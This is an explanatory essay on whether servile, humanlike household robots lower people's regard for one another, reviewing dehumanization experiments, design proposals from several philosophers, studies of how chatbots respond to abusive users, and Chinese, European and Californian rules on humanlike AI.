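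Emma might be more worrying than a game in one respect. A game has a beginning and an end, and its rules give the player a reason to shoot. A family gives Emma orders in the same kitchen where they talk to one another, and in much the same words. If the children who learned "bungo" kept track of whom they were talking to, that may be partly because the situations were easy to tell apart.

The comparison with animals has a different weakness. Even if people who are cruel to animals are also more often violent toward people, the cruelty may not cause the violence, because violent people may attack whoever is within reach. Researchers can't ethically test this by assigning children to hurt animals. They could come much closer to a proper experiment with machines, without having to tell any child to abuse a machine.

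Researchers could instead vary what the machine does, by lending robots or voice assistants to several hundred families for a year. Some families would get Emma as the company designed it, with a woman's voice and a habit of thanking people who insult it. Others would get a version that ignored insults, or one that calmly objected to them. Others would get a machine that did the same chores but had no name, face or conversation, and a final group would get nothing until the year was over. Observers who didn't know which family had which machine could then watch how the children spoke to a new babysitter and how the parents treated a waiter who brought the wrong order.

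None of the studies described here has done this. The companion trial lasted three weeks and relied on questionnaires. The other randomized experiments measured people during the task or within minutes of it. Only Bernays and colleagues assigned people to treat a machine well or badly. The flattery experiments varied just one part of servility, agreement. None of them compared a machine that people own and command with one that can refuse.

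## Whether humanlike machines make people seem less human

A humanlike machine might lower people's opinion of one another even if everyone treats it well. Suppose a family is always polite to its robot and, over the months, comes to think of it as something like a person, though a rather shallow one. If the family's general idea of a person expands to include the robot, real people may start to seem a little shallow too.

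In *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill (2024) report five experiments on whether humanlike machines make people seem less human. They call the process *assimilation*, in which people's judgment of a category moves toward their judgment of an example that has come to seem similar. For instance, people trust politicians in general less after thinking about one involved in a scandal. The opposite process, *contrast*, occurs when an example seems too unusual to include in the category, so people use it as a standard for comparison. People rate themselves as more athletic after comparing themselves with the racing driver Niki Lauda, but less athletic after comparing themselves with Michael Jordan.

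Nearly everyone thinks machines have less of a mind than people do. A machine that seems to belong with people should therefore make them seem less human, while one that is plainly a different kind of thing should make them seem more human by comparison.

### Agency and experience

Psychologists use the term *mind perception* for how much agency and experience people attribute to something. *Agency* is the capacity to plan, remember and act on purpose, and *experience* is the capacity to feel things such as pain, pleasure or fear. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* notes that people usually grant machines some agency but hardly any experience. People also tend to see feeling as more central to being human than planning.

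Dehumanization means attributing less of a human mind or human nature to people. It can be *mechanistic*, denying them warmth and depth as if they were machines, or *animalistic*, denying them reason, refinement and self-restraint as if they were animals. People can do either without believing that others are literally subhuman. For example, a customer who assumes that the woman at the call center doesn't mind being shouted at is dehumanizing her slightly, in the mechanistic sense.

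### The dancing robot

In their first study, Kim and McGill showed 195 people online a short video of Atlas, a two-legged robot, either dancing to music or doing parkour. Everyone then read the same description of Atlas as a search-and-rescue machine. In what looked like a separate survey, they considered three changes a company might make: replacing factory workers' lunches with nutrition shakes, housing workers in capsules the size of a single bed, and making them wear wristbands that track every movement.

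Support for these changes averaged 3.04 on a seven-point scale after the dancing and 2.64 after the parkour, a difference of 0.38 standard deviations. Both groups mostly opposed them. Participants attributed somewhat more mind to the dancing robot, but rated its capacity for feeling at only 1.76 out of 7, compared with 1.45 for the parkour robot.

This study didn't measure how human the workers seemed to participants, so it can't show that participants dehumanized them. The shakes, capsules and wristbands all sound futuristic, and a dancing robot may simply have made people more receptive to novelties. Kim and McGill found no difference in mood when they tested the videos on 80 other people, but a test that small could easily miss a slight difference.

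The second study measured views of human beings directly. Its 451 participants watched the same videos, imagined a random stranger, and rated how well eight descriptions fitted that stranger, such as "mechanical and cold, like a robot" and "refined and cultured". On a seven-point scale, where higher scores mean more dehumanization, people who had seen the dancing robot averaged 3.32 and those who had seen the parkour robot averaged 2.99.

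For half the participants, Kim and McGill added a paragraph saying that the robot could detect infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays and see through thick walls. Among these participants the result reversed, and the dancing robot produced less dehumanization than the parkour robot (2.83 against 3.16). Kim and McGill interpret this as a contrast effect. The reversal also counts against the idea that impressive machines make people feel inferior, because X-ray vision should then have increased dehumanization.

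The reversal is good evidence that mood alone doesn't explain the result, since people saw the same dance with both descriptions. But it also means that dancing made no difference overall. Averaged across the two descriptions, scores were about 3.08 after both videos. Kim and McGill also inferred from the result, without checking, that the extra paragraph had made participants put the robot in a different category.

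### Feeling machines and thinking machines

If any humanlike ability were enough to cause assimilation, a very intelligent machine should make people seem less human even if it showed no feeling. In the third study, 651 people read about one of three fictitious mental health services. EmpathicMind was a virtual therapist that responded to patients' emotions, InsightMind analyzed brain scans and recommended treatments, and Mind Pre-check only summarized questionnaires.

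Readers of the EmpathicMind description dehumanized strangers the most, with an average score of 3.12, compared with 2.92 for InsightMind and 2.86 for Mind Pre-check. The last two didn't differ significantly. EmpathicMind made strangers seem colder and more mechanical, but not significantly more like animals. So the harm, if there is one, seems to come from a machine's apparent feelings rather than its intelligence.

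Research on why people attribute minds to AI fits the first half of this theory. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 2,702 Americans read about an imaginary assistant called Corion. In the first experiment, some participants read that Corion set its own goals and acted independently. They rated its mind about 28 points higher on a 100-point scale than participants who read about a Corion that could do neither. In the second, some read that Corion had moods and felt intense pleasure at a cool breeze, which raised the ratings by about 45 points. Sentience also had a larger effect than autonomy in the two experiments that varied both.

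Participants were partly repeating what they had read, but people who read only about Corion's feelings also concluded that it could make its own decisions. People who read about its independence inferred less readily that it could feel.

Studies of actual chatbots have had similar results. In more than 2,000 chatbot interactions involving 115 people, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found that warmth and an apparent grasp of the user's feelings predicted how humanlike the chatbot seemed, while competence did not. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) found that humanlike design made a chatbot seem more human but not more intelligent. Emma's cheerful manner would presumably do more than its skill with laundry to make the family see a mind in it. Lonely people, who are perhaps the most likely to buy a companion, also tend to see AI as more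 human, according to research reviewed by Guingrich and Graziano.

None of this shows that people seem less human as a result. Another possible explanation for the EmpathicMind result is that strangers seemed cold by comparison, because participants rated how warm a stranger would be just after reading about a therapist with "remarkable empathy". In a supplementary experiment with 127 people, which Kim and McGill describe in their *Methodological Details Appendix*, participants even read that devices might soon "support us emotionally better than people around us".

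That would be contrast rather than assimilation, though both would produce the same scores. In Kim and McGill's account, a machine lowers people's standing because it seems almost human but not quite. Under the alternative, it does so because it seems nicer than humans, so Emma, which never gets tired or irritable, could have that effect even on a family who never thought of it as a person.

### Assimilation in numbers

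In the fourth study, 280 participants read one of two articles about AI. One described AI as astonishingly good at responding to emotion, and the other said that it often misread emotions and couldn't really feel them. Participants then rated AI agents and a random stranger on the same scale, from 0 ("pure object with no intelligence at all") to 100 (a fully developed and emotionally mature human being).

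| Average rating | After reading that AI is emotionally limited | After reading that AI is emotionally capable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents | 26.63 | 40.89 | +14.26 |
| A random stranger | 83.43 | 77.76 | −5.67 |
| Gap between them | 56.80 | 36.87 | −19.93 |

The gap between ratings of people and ratings of AI was about 20 points smaller among participants who had read about emotionally capable AI. Most of the difference came from higher ratings of the AI, but more than a quarter came from lower ratings of people.

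It may seem odd that a more humanlike machine should lower the rating of people, since averaging in a better example ought to raise it. A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose people would rate a stranger at 83.43 if they weren't thinking about AI, and that reading about emotionally capable AI leads them to mix it into their idea of a person with weight *w*. Then:

77.76 = (1 − *w*) × 83.43 + *w* × 40.89

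This gives *w* = 5.67 ÷ 42.54, or about 0.13, as if AI now made up 13 percent of their idea of a person. The rating falls because AI has become part of that idea, even though the AI they have in mind is more impressive than the one in the other article.

On this model, a machine that seemed fully human would do no damage, because mixing in another 83.43 changes nothing. If *w* grew in proportion to how human the AI seemed, the damage would be greatest when people rated the AI at about 42, half as high as a person, and would then shrink. That proportion is only a guess, and two articles are too few to establish the shape of the curve. Kim and McGill also suggest that the effect might not keep growing, but for a different reason. Robots with realistic skin and hair can threaten people's sense of being special, which might lead them to value other humans more. Kim and McGill left such robots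 out of their experiments to study the effects of an apparent mind separately from those of a lifelike body, so their results are a poor guide to the effects of a very lifelike Emma.

The model is also valid only if 83.43 is what people would have said without reading anything, and Kim and McGill had no group that read nothing to confirm this. The article on AI's limits, which mentioned the "intrinsic human empathy and intuition" that machines lack, may have raised people's opinion of strangers while the other article had no effect. Research by Santoro and Monin makes this plausible. In four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants, people who had read about advances in AI rated traits that AI seemed to lack, such as having a personality or beliefs, as more essential to being human.

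### Gift cards and donations

Participants in the fourth study could also win a $25 gift card. They read an article about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses, then chose whether the card would be for Amazon or Costco. Sixty-five percent of those who had read about emotionally capable AI chose Amazon, compared with 52 percent of the others. Kim and McGill take this to mean that the first group was less troubled by how Amazon treats its workers.

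But Amazon is a technology company, and an admiring article about AI could by itself make people think better of it. Kim and McGill's theory is that seeing AI as more humanlike leads participants to see people as less humanlike, which in turn leads them to choose the Amazon card. They estimated that this process accounted for 0.04 of the 0.51 difference in log-odds. Lower ratings of people therefore seem to explain less than a tenth of the difference, although a single rating is a crude measure and could understate their role.

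The supplementary experiment with 127 people found a similar difference, 93 percent versus 74 percent. When 40 other people chose a card after reading only about Amazon, 80 percent picked Amazon. This falls between the two figures, but 40 people are too few to tell which AI article had changed people's choices.

In the fifth study, 331 participants read about a talking customer-service assistant that either adjusted its tone to customers' emotions or wrote summaries of their problems. Those who read about the emotional assistant rated a human operator as slightly less human (83.7 against 88.3 on the 100-point scale). They were also less likely to donate a 25-cent bonus to a fund for customer-service workers' mental health (37 percent against 50 percent).

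The second description also included a detail missing from the first, that the assistant passed complex problems to "the most suitable human operator". This detail reminded readers how much customers depend on operators, which could explain both the higher rating and the extra donations.

A larger supplementary experiment, with 844 people, avoids both of these problems. Participants saw one of two versions of an online furniture shop with an AI designer. In the humanlike version, a mascot with eyes and limbs introduced the service in the first person, and customers could chat naturally with the AI. The plain version had no mascot, and customers chose from menus. Participants who saw the humanlike version said they would give 1,318 of a possible 5,000 bonus points (about $13) to the housing charity Habitat for Humanity, while those who saw the plain one said they would give 1,716 (about $17).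 When the shop had no AI, the mascot made no significant difference, so a mascot may not be enough by itself to reduce giving. The experiment didn't measure how human anyone seemed to participants, so it can't show that people gave less because of dehumanization.

### How large and how lasting

Most of these effects are between 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations, about the same size as the increase in the harshness of people's judgments after they worked with an AI partner. The figure for the strangers in the fourth study is 0.27.

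Kim and McGill preregistered all five studies and published their data, which makes it less likely that they picked favorable analyses. Still, several results only just reached statistical significance. Even if the true effects were exactly as large as the ones they found, five of their comparisons of how human people seemed (two from the second study and one each from the third, fourth and fifth) would all reach significance only about one time in ten. Kim and McGill may have been lucky, or the true effects may be smaller than the ones they found.

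An independent replication would help, but nobody seems to have published one, successful or not. Related research is mixed. *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) argues that robot workers may lead people to notice what they have in common with people of other groups, which is closer to contrast. *Humanizing animals does not reduce blatant dehumanization by children or adults* (Zhou, Bowie and colleagues, 2024) found that attributing feelings and beliefs to animals made them seem more like humans but didn't change open contempt for other groups of people.

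It is also unclear how long any effect lasts. Participants in the five main studies watched a video or read a page of text, then answered questions within minutes. None of them talked to a machine, although the London School of Economics, where Kim works, announced the research under the headline *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse*. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people who had a brief exchange with a chatbot shifted their values toward self-interest by a similar or slightly larger amount, and the shift had almost vanished by a later phase of the experiment. Living with Emma might renew such an effect every day, or the family might get used to Emma and stop thinking of it as anything like a person.

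Kim told Dolan (2025), in *Assimilation-induced dehumanization*, that studying how these effects develop over time would be especially important. The Oxford Internet Institute is now trying to do that with a randomized trial in its project *The Social Effects of AI Interaction*, scheduled to run through December 2026. The project follows people over several months of chatbot use to see whether they come to judge, help or harm others differently. It will also test whether chatbots that seem female change what users believe about women.

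The dehumanization scale is another difficulty, because "superficial", "cold" and "unsophisticated" are insults as well as denials of humanity. Participants may simply have thought a little worse of strangers. Brennan et al. (2024), in *Attribution of undesirable character traits rather than trait-based dehumanization*, found this problem in research on criminals. How harshly people wanted to punish criminals depended on the bad traits they saw in them, not on whether they denied them human traits. *Dehumanization after all* defends the idea that people dehumanize others beyond merely disliking them, but warns against measuring this with a few traits and without controlling for how desirable those traits are. Kim and McGill used eight traits, but they found in their first study that the dancing robot hadn't changed participants' general attitude toward humans, which is some evidence that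 dislike isn't the whole explanation.

### Human likeness without servitude

These studies varied how human a machine seemed, especially how emotional, but not whether anyone owned it or whether it could refuse an order. Atlas was a rescue robot in both videos, and both customer-service assistants were there to serve. If the results hold up, they would apply equally to a warm, talkative robot that had no owner and could refuse orders, and they would give no reason to worry about a silent machine that obeyed every command. A critic who thinks the trouble with Emma is its obedience therefore can't rely on these studies.

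Obedience might still make things worse. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* cites research in which people with power were more likely to treat their subordinates as objects, and Emma's family has complete power over Emma. Perhaps people who come to see humans as more like Emma also come to think that humans should always be available, or that they are interchangeable.

That would be a more serious change than any these experiments measured. Human worth is not supposed to depend on what someone can think or feel. Parents believe a newborn has far less agency than they do, but they don't conclude that it matters less or could be replaced by another baby. Similarly, a participant who rates a stranger at 78 instead of 83 may still think that nobody could take the stranger's place. To find out whether servants like Emma weaken that belief, researchers would have to compare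 equally warm machines that can and can't say no, then ask people how readily they would exchange one human being for another.

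## Design norms for humanlike products

Companies choose how their robots look and sound long before anyone runs experiments of that kind. They face what Cappuccio and colleagues call the "anthropomorphizing while dehumanizing robots paradox". A company makes a social robot seem human so that customers will grow attached to it, but sells it as an instrument they can command and discard, so the more human it seems, the more it resembles a slave.

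This is a tension rather than a strict contradiction, since many people love a dog they own, and readers grieve for Anna Karenina and then put the book away. But a dog's owner has duties to the dog, and readers can't give Anna Karenina orders. Emma differs from both because a family can be fond of it and order it about all day without having any duties to it.

Cappuccio and colleagues consider two solutions and are satisfied with neither. Designers could make robots less humanlike, but then children, disabled patients and elderly people might not trust them enough to cooperate. Designers could instead encourage users to care about their robots, but some users would then become too attached to dispose of them, and affection for something they still own and command might make the tension worse.

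Making robots less humanlike may have fewer drawbacks than this suggests. *All Too Human?*, a 2024 Google DeepMind review by Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, cites research suggesting that humanlike robots in healthcare can make people feel ashamed and reluctant to share important information. Someone who needs help in the bathroom may prefer a robot that looks like a machine.

### Plainly a machine

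Joanna Bryson would make the robot's status obvious. Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, defends four claims:

1. Servants are good and useful, as long as nobody is dehumanized.
2. Something can do a servant's job even if it isn't a person, and robots can.
3. Owning a robot is natural, and there is nothing wrong with it.
4. We shouldn't let anyone mistake a robot for a person.

Bryson (2015), in "Clones should not be slaves", explained that robots shouldn't be humanlike because somebody will always own them. In the title of her earlier paper, "Robots Should Be Slaves", she used "slaves" to mean servants that people own, not enslaved people. She had assumed everyone agrees that no human can be a slave, and so expected the title to emphasize that robots aren't human.

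Part of her argument is that calling a machine human devalues real people, and she gives some practical reasons. People have limited time for relationships, so time spent on a machine leaves less for neighbors. Institutions can also use machines to avoid responsibility. An unstaffed railway station usually works well, but if a train skips its stop at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologize or to find the passengers a taxi to the airport. Similarly, if Emma scalded a child, the company might prefer to talk about Emma's mistake rather than its own.

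Under Bryson's design rules, robots should not look human if designers can avoid it. Companies should back up robots' memories off-site and mass-produce their bodies, so that nobody would hesitate over whether to save a robot or a human from a burning building. Nobody should program a robot to suffer. Owners should be able to access a robot's program as well as talk to it, because this would give them a more accurate idea of what it is.

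Emma's critics are disturbed by how easily the company can replace it, but Bryson considers replaceability a safeguard. These views are compatible, because replacing a robot that looks like an appliance suggests nothing about people, and the ease of replacing it reminds its owner that it is a machine. Emma's makers have followed only half of this advice, since they made the robot replaceable but gave it a woman's name and voice.

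It is less clear how machinelike a robot has to be. Bryson allows for household assistants with distinct personalities, one for each member of the family, that appear on the nearest screen. This seems to invite the confusion she wants to prevent. She answers that some people talk to their plants, and their friends and relatives remind them that plants don't understand, but plants don't reply as these assistants do. Some human features may also be justified because homes are built for human bodies. A robot with legs and hands can climb the stairs and open the cupboards, though it doesn't need a face to do so.

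### Reactions that fit the machine

In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) propose an Emotional Alignment Design Policy, under which an AI should provoke reactions that match its real moral status. This rule could also cover future machines with feelings. Schwitzgebel had low expectations of ASIMO, a four-foot walking robot made by Honda, when he went to see it at Disneyland. By the end of the show, he thought he would be very reluctant to blow its head off with a shotgun, even though it had no more capacity for suffering than his laptop, which he thought he might enjoy shooting.

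Someone could die if people wrongly believe that a machine has feelings. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine that the robot ASIMO and a stranger both fall off a ship, and a passenger saves ASIMO instead of the stranger because the robot convincingly cries out that it is dying. People might also neglect a machine that really does suffer if it looks like a box. An AI with feelings like ours should therefore look as if it has them.

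Schwitzgebel and Garza don't object to cute toys or to Japan's helper robots for the elderly, because hardly anyone would sacrifice important human interests for them. Emma would probably be acceptable by the same standard, since the family may be fond of it but wouldn't leave Grandpa in a fire to save it. Emma's thanks for insults might even count in its favor, because the robot doesn't mind them, but the line depicts a *woman* who doesn't mind them. Emotional alignment can stop people from valuing machines too much, but it doesn't address what a machine's behavior implies about people.

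Their other proposal, the Excluded Middle Policy, is to create only AIs whose moral status is clear. Otherwise, society might enslave and kill beings that matter without realizing it, or sacrifice real people's interests for machines that have none. Under this policy, a company could not build a robot that it suspects is a person and then avoid investigating. But the policy is hard to apply without a good theory of consciousness, which Schwitzgebel and Garza say we have a moral duty to develop if AI keeps advancing.

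### Courtesy toward a servant

In *The Virtuous Servant Owner*, Mois Navon agrees with Bryson that a robot is an instrument people own, but he would accept its human likeness and ask owners to behave better. His model is a passage by the medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides, who wrote that the law allowed a master to work a heathen slave relentlessly, but that virtue and wisdom required much more of the master. Maimonides said a master should share every dish with his slaves and feed them before he sat down to eat. He should never humiliate them, and he should speak calmly and listen to their complaints.

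Navon considers human slavery indefensible, however kind the master, but he thinks a kind master's conduct is a good guide for robot owners. They should say "please" and "thank you" to a robot and never shout at it or hit it. He also wants them to keep thinking of it as a servant, or even a slave. He argues that an owner who starts to see his robot as a person will have to see himself as a slaveholder, and that his disgust at that idea should remind him that the robot is a machine. For similar reasons, Navon opposes selling robots as companions.

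Jordan Wales has suggested that a user who feels empathy for a robot could redirect the feeling to the unknown people whose conversations shaped its personality. Navon finds this impractical and says it would be like trying to think about a child's parents while talking to the child.

Navon raises an obvious objection to his own approach. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland, remembered a mistress who was warm and tenderhearted until owning a slave made her cruel. Navon replies that she became cruel because she believed she had to treat a slave as less than human and force him to obey, whereas an obedient robot would never give its owner a reason to use force. That may be true, but it doesn't address the worry that people will get used to a servant who never says no.

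Navon thinks a humanlike robot should say no to mistreatment. Maimonides told masters to listen to their slaves' complaints, so Navon wants robots to complain too, and an owner who screamed at one would hear calm objections. He reasons that an owner whose robot argues back isn't in the position of a slaveholder, because a slave would have cowered. He doesn't claim that the objections would make the owner a better person. He also sees nothing wrong with switching the robot off, and an owner who can end a complaint that way hasn't given up much power.

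Maimonides's rules spared real people hunger and humiliation, whereas courtesy toward Emma benefits only the family, and only if it improves how they treat people, which there is little evidence that it does. Navon's advice also casts the owner as a gracious master, which is how many slaveholders liked to see themselves. It might improve an owner's manners without changing what the product expresses.

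### Not building it

The philosopher Alexander Pruss rejects the whole project. Pruss (2026), in *We should not make human-like AI*, presents a dilemma:

1. An AI that behaves like a human either is a person or isn't.
2. If it is a person, we shouldn't deliberately make it.
3. If it isn't a person, we shouldn't deliberately make it either.
4. So we shouldn't deliberately make AI that behaves like a human.

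For the second premise, Pruss argues that people make artifacts to serve their purposes, and that making a person to serve a purpose treats that person as a mere means. He thinks this is true even if the purpose is for the AI to live its own free life. That seems too strict, since many couples have a child hoping it will have a good life of its own, and we don't accuse them of using the child.

His practical arguments are more persuasive. Keeping a digital person running would eventually cost little, so we might have a duty to do it indefinitely, and future generations would inherit that duty without choosing it. Training also involves a vast amount of negative feedback, and nobody knows how unpleasant that might be for an AI that could feel it.

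The third premise is the one that applies to Emma. Humanlike behavior evokes feelings that are appropriate only toward persons, and Pruss thinks some of these feelings are part of how we recognize a person's dignity. If people regularly have them toward a thing without dignity, the distinction between persons and things blurs. Kim and McGill found that emotionally capable AI made strangers seem less human, which fits this prediction, though the effects were small and may not last.

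Puppets and actors also evoke such feelings, and audiences don't seem to lose track of who is a person. Pruss could answer that a play ends, whereas Emma is in the kitchen every morning. But his conclusion would still count against almost any chatbot that converses fluently, since it behaves like a human in some respects, and a woman with severe arthritis might have to give up a helper she could simply talk to. A company could address much of his concern by removing whatever makes people respond to the machine as a person, which requires considering its features separately.

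### Feature by feature

Akbulut and colleagues list 19 features that can make an AI seem human. Some are physical, such as a face or fluid movement. Others are things the AI might say, such as that it used to live in Shanghai, that it hasn't eaten since yesterday, or that it feels lonely when the user is away. Companies add some of these features deliberately, but others come from the text they train their models on, so a company may have to work to make its product less humanlike. In research that Akbulut and colleagues cite, a fifth of the dialogues in common training sources mentioned behavior, such as crying at a movie, that would make a machine sound human.

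Most of the risks Akbulut and colleagues identify concern the user's own interests. People may reveal private information, follow bad advice or feel guilty about neglecting a machine's supposed needs. They list the worry about human worth among more speculative harms, under the heading "degradation". People who grow used to AI may come to treat one another as they treat it and value human individuality less, and assistants with female voices may entrench stereotypes. Akbulut and colleagues say that these predictions alone can't guide design. They recommend that developers weigh the benefits of each humanlike feature against its risks before adding it.

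The table does this for the features of Emma that matter most to the debate about human worth.

| Feature | Possible norm | Argument it answers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face and voice | Use speech and a human shape where they help, but keep them plainly artificial | Owning something so humanlike resembles slavery | Little on very lifelike faces and bodies |
| Name and gender | Don't give a servant a woman's name and voice by default | The product expresses a low view of women | Users apply stereotypes to assistants; little is known about how they later treat women |
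| Displayed emotion | Don't have a household robot claim feelings or a love of serving | Machines that seem to feel make people seem less human | Several short experiments, with small effects |
| Gratitude for insults | Remove it | It depicts a woman without self-respect | A matter of interpretation; no experiments on its effects |
| Response to abuse | Decline the insult but continue necessary work | A submissive servant spoils its owner | Tests of assistants' replies, but not of users' later conduct |
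| Rewards for politeness | Make them optional | Giving curt orders becomes a habit | Weak |
| Retirement | Give notice and don't stage a plea | Replacing the servant resembles replacing a person | No experiments |

Speech is useful to someone with wet hands, but Emma doesn't have to sigh or laugh. Akbulut and colleagues cite a study in which people felt more emotional trust in an assistant with a realistic voice than in one with a synthetic voice. Feeling close to a robot is a poor reason to trust it with a hot pan, though a company might choose a realistic voice for that effect. The company could give people a better reason to trust the robot by showing how often it drops things.

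A company could at least stop encouraging users to think of its AI servant as a woman by giving it a neutral name and voice, or by offering a choice of voices, as Siri does.

The case against machines displaying emotion has the most experimental support, but the right norm depends on what the machine is for. A robot that keeps a lonely person company may do its job better if it seems warm, while one that washes dishes has much less need to say that the work makes it happy. It can still show useful information such as its battery level, as NEO does.

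The easiest decision is to remove the lines in which the product thanks users for insulting it, because no lonely or disabled customer depends on them. The company can see that these lines are demeaning without knowing whether they make teenagers ruder.

### When the user is abusive

Once the company removes the thanks, it has to decide what Emma should do instead. Today's chatbots offer several examples. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI models in July 2026. Each conversation began with a harmless request, such as help with a piece of writing. Over five messages, the user became frustrated, then insulting, and finally persistently abusive. The researchers held 48 of these conversations with each model, half in English and half in Chinese. Three other AI models classified the replies, and human coders checked many of the labels.

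In reply to the last message, Gemini 3.1 Pro ended the exchange in half of its conversations, typically with a line such as "Understood. I will leave the conversation here", and it never commented on the user's tone. GPT-5.6 Sol ended 31 percent of its conversations, Qwen3 Max 27 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 21 percent. The other four models never did. Claude Fable 5 objected to the abuse in 47 of 48 replies and always offered further help, but it did some of the work in only seven. Grok 4.5 kept working in 44 replies.

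These differences show how much freedom a company has, but they don't show which reply is best for users, because the abusive messages came from a script and there were no users to influence. Guey and colleagues also tested the models without the instructions a company would normally add to a product. They didn't count apologies or expressions of sympathy, so an assistant that kept working could have been either dignified or groveling.

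Ending the exchange may suit a chatbot better than a household robot, since a woman who curses at Emma because her hands hurt still needs her dinner. An example reply from Guey and colleagues would suit her better: "I can help, but I will not engage with insults."

Even this reply makes Emma seem a little more like a person, since it suggests that there is someone there to insult. A designer who wants to discourage abuse may therefore make the robot more humanlike, which is what Bryson and Pruss want to avoid. A flat refusal can reduce the problem because it implies less than saying that the insult hurt, which would be claiming a feeling Emma doesn't have.

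Bryson suggests a less humanlike alternative. Like a car alarm, a robot could detect ill treatment and alert its owner without pretending to suffer. It could perhaps also avoid the person responsible in the meantime. In Emma's case, the parents would get a message about their teenager. Some parents might welcome that, but a machine that reports on household members creates a different problem.

Some companies let a system end the conversation. Guey and colleagues mention that Anthropic has deployed one that can do this in a narrow range of abusive cases. When Anthropic gave some Claude models this ability in August 2025, it presented the feature mainly as a precaution in case the models have welfare of their own. The policy therefore mainly concerns whether a machine can itself be wronged. It might also teach users that abuse has consequences, although they can immediately start a new conversation.

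### Please and goodbye

In 2018, Amazon and Google introduced features that praised children for saying "please" to their voice assistants. Navon recommends this kind of courtesy, and it addresses the fear that children will get used to giving curt orders. But the children who learned to say "bungo" to a cartoon mostly didn't use the word with a stranger, and Burton and Gaskin found no link between adults' politeness to assistants and their politeness in general. Insisting on "please" could also teach a child that the machine has feelings to consider, which is a reason to leave the choice to parents.

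A company could make Emma polite to the family instead. In the sticker experiment, children became more generous after watching a generous robot, so they might also pick up good manners from a courteous one. Nobody would have to pretend that the robot deserved thanks.

The most important question is whether people start to expect human helpers to behave like Emma. To study such expectations, Reinecke and Earp have proposed asking participants how much a relationship, such as that between a supervisor and an assistant, ought to involve care, exchange, hierarchy or sex, first when both are human and then when one is an AI. Researchers could adapt this method to compare families who had lived with different versions of Emma. If a family had come to expect more obedience from a human housekeeper, that would be much better evidence than a low rating of a stranger's pun.

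Akbulut and colleagues cite interviews in which people who felt close to a voice assistant were reluctant to replace it with an equally capable one. A company might be tempted to exploit this reluctance by having Emma plead to stay when the lease is about to end, which would manipulate the customer.

When a family exchanges its Emma for a new machine, the impression that a person is being replaced comes largely from treating each machine as an individual. People think of Siri as a service that runs on whatever phone they have, so they don't think it has died when they buy a new phone. If the company described Emma in the same way and moved the family's settings to the new machine, the exchange would look less like trading one housekeeper for another. This is close to Bryson's recommendation that robots have backed-up memories and interchangeable bodies.

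Anthropic has moved in the other direction. In November 2025, it committed to preserving the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record their preferences. Its reasons included safety, users' attachment to particular models, and the models' possible welfare. The commitment makes the models less disposable in the sense used here, because it limits what the company may delete. This seems a reasonable precaution if a model might be a person, but if it is clearly just a machine, interviewing it encourages the confusion that Bryson warned about.

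### What the law requires

China now has the most detailed rules specifically for humanlike AI. Five government departments issued them jointly, and they took effect on July 15, 2026. Their official aims include healthy development of the industry, national security and the protection of citizens' rights (Chen, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, 2026). The rules cover services that imitate a human personality and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction (full text in Japanese in City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). They exempt customer service, work assistants and educational tools that don't involve such interaction. The rules might therefore cover Emma as a confidante but not as a housekeeper.

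Companies covered by the rules must make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI, and must remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use. They may not offer minors a virtual relative or romantic partner. When a user wants to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. A company that plans to shut down a service must tell users in advance if it can. This requirement reflects people's attachment to these products, but the company owes the notice to users, not to the AI.

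A few provisions come closer to human worth. Companies may not generate verbal abuse or other content that harms a user's dignity. They may not pander to users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer, or aim to replace social interaction. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, describe the rules as part of a wider response to humanlike AI's possible effects on people's psychology, behavior and relationships. Related Chinese standards for humanoid robots cover physical safety and responsibility for accidents.

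So Chinese law aims at more than deception and safety. It protects users' dignity from the machine, but it has no rule about users who abuse the machine and does not specifically prohibit a servant that represents women as submissive. A regulator might be able to object to Emma's thanks under the rule against content likely to lead minors into bad habits. The fines are small for a large company, at most 200,000 yuan even when someone's life or health has suffered, but regulators can also order a company to stop providing the service.

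European and Californian rules focus on deception and safety. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems so that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot isn't human.

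Legislators have good reasons to start with disclosure notices. A regulator can check whether a notice appeared on the screen much more easily than it can decide whether a voice is demeaning, and a law against disrespectful machines might also cover satire or a play with a robot in it. But requiring a notice leaves the design of Emma's character mostly to the company. The teenager who called Emma a stupid cow already knew it was an AI, and a notice would not stop the robot from thanking him for the insult.
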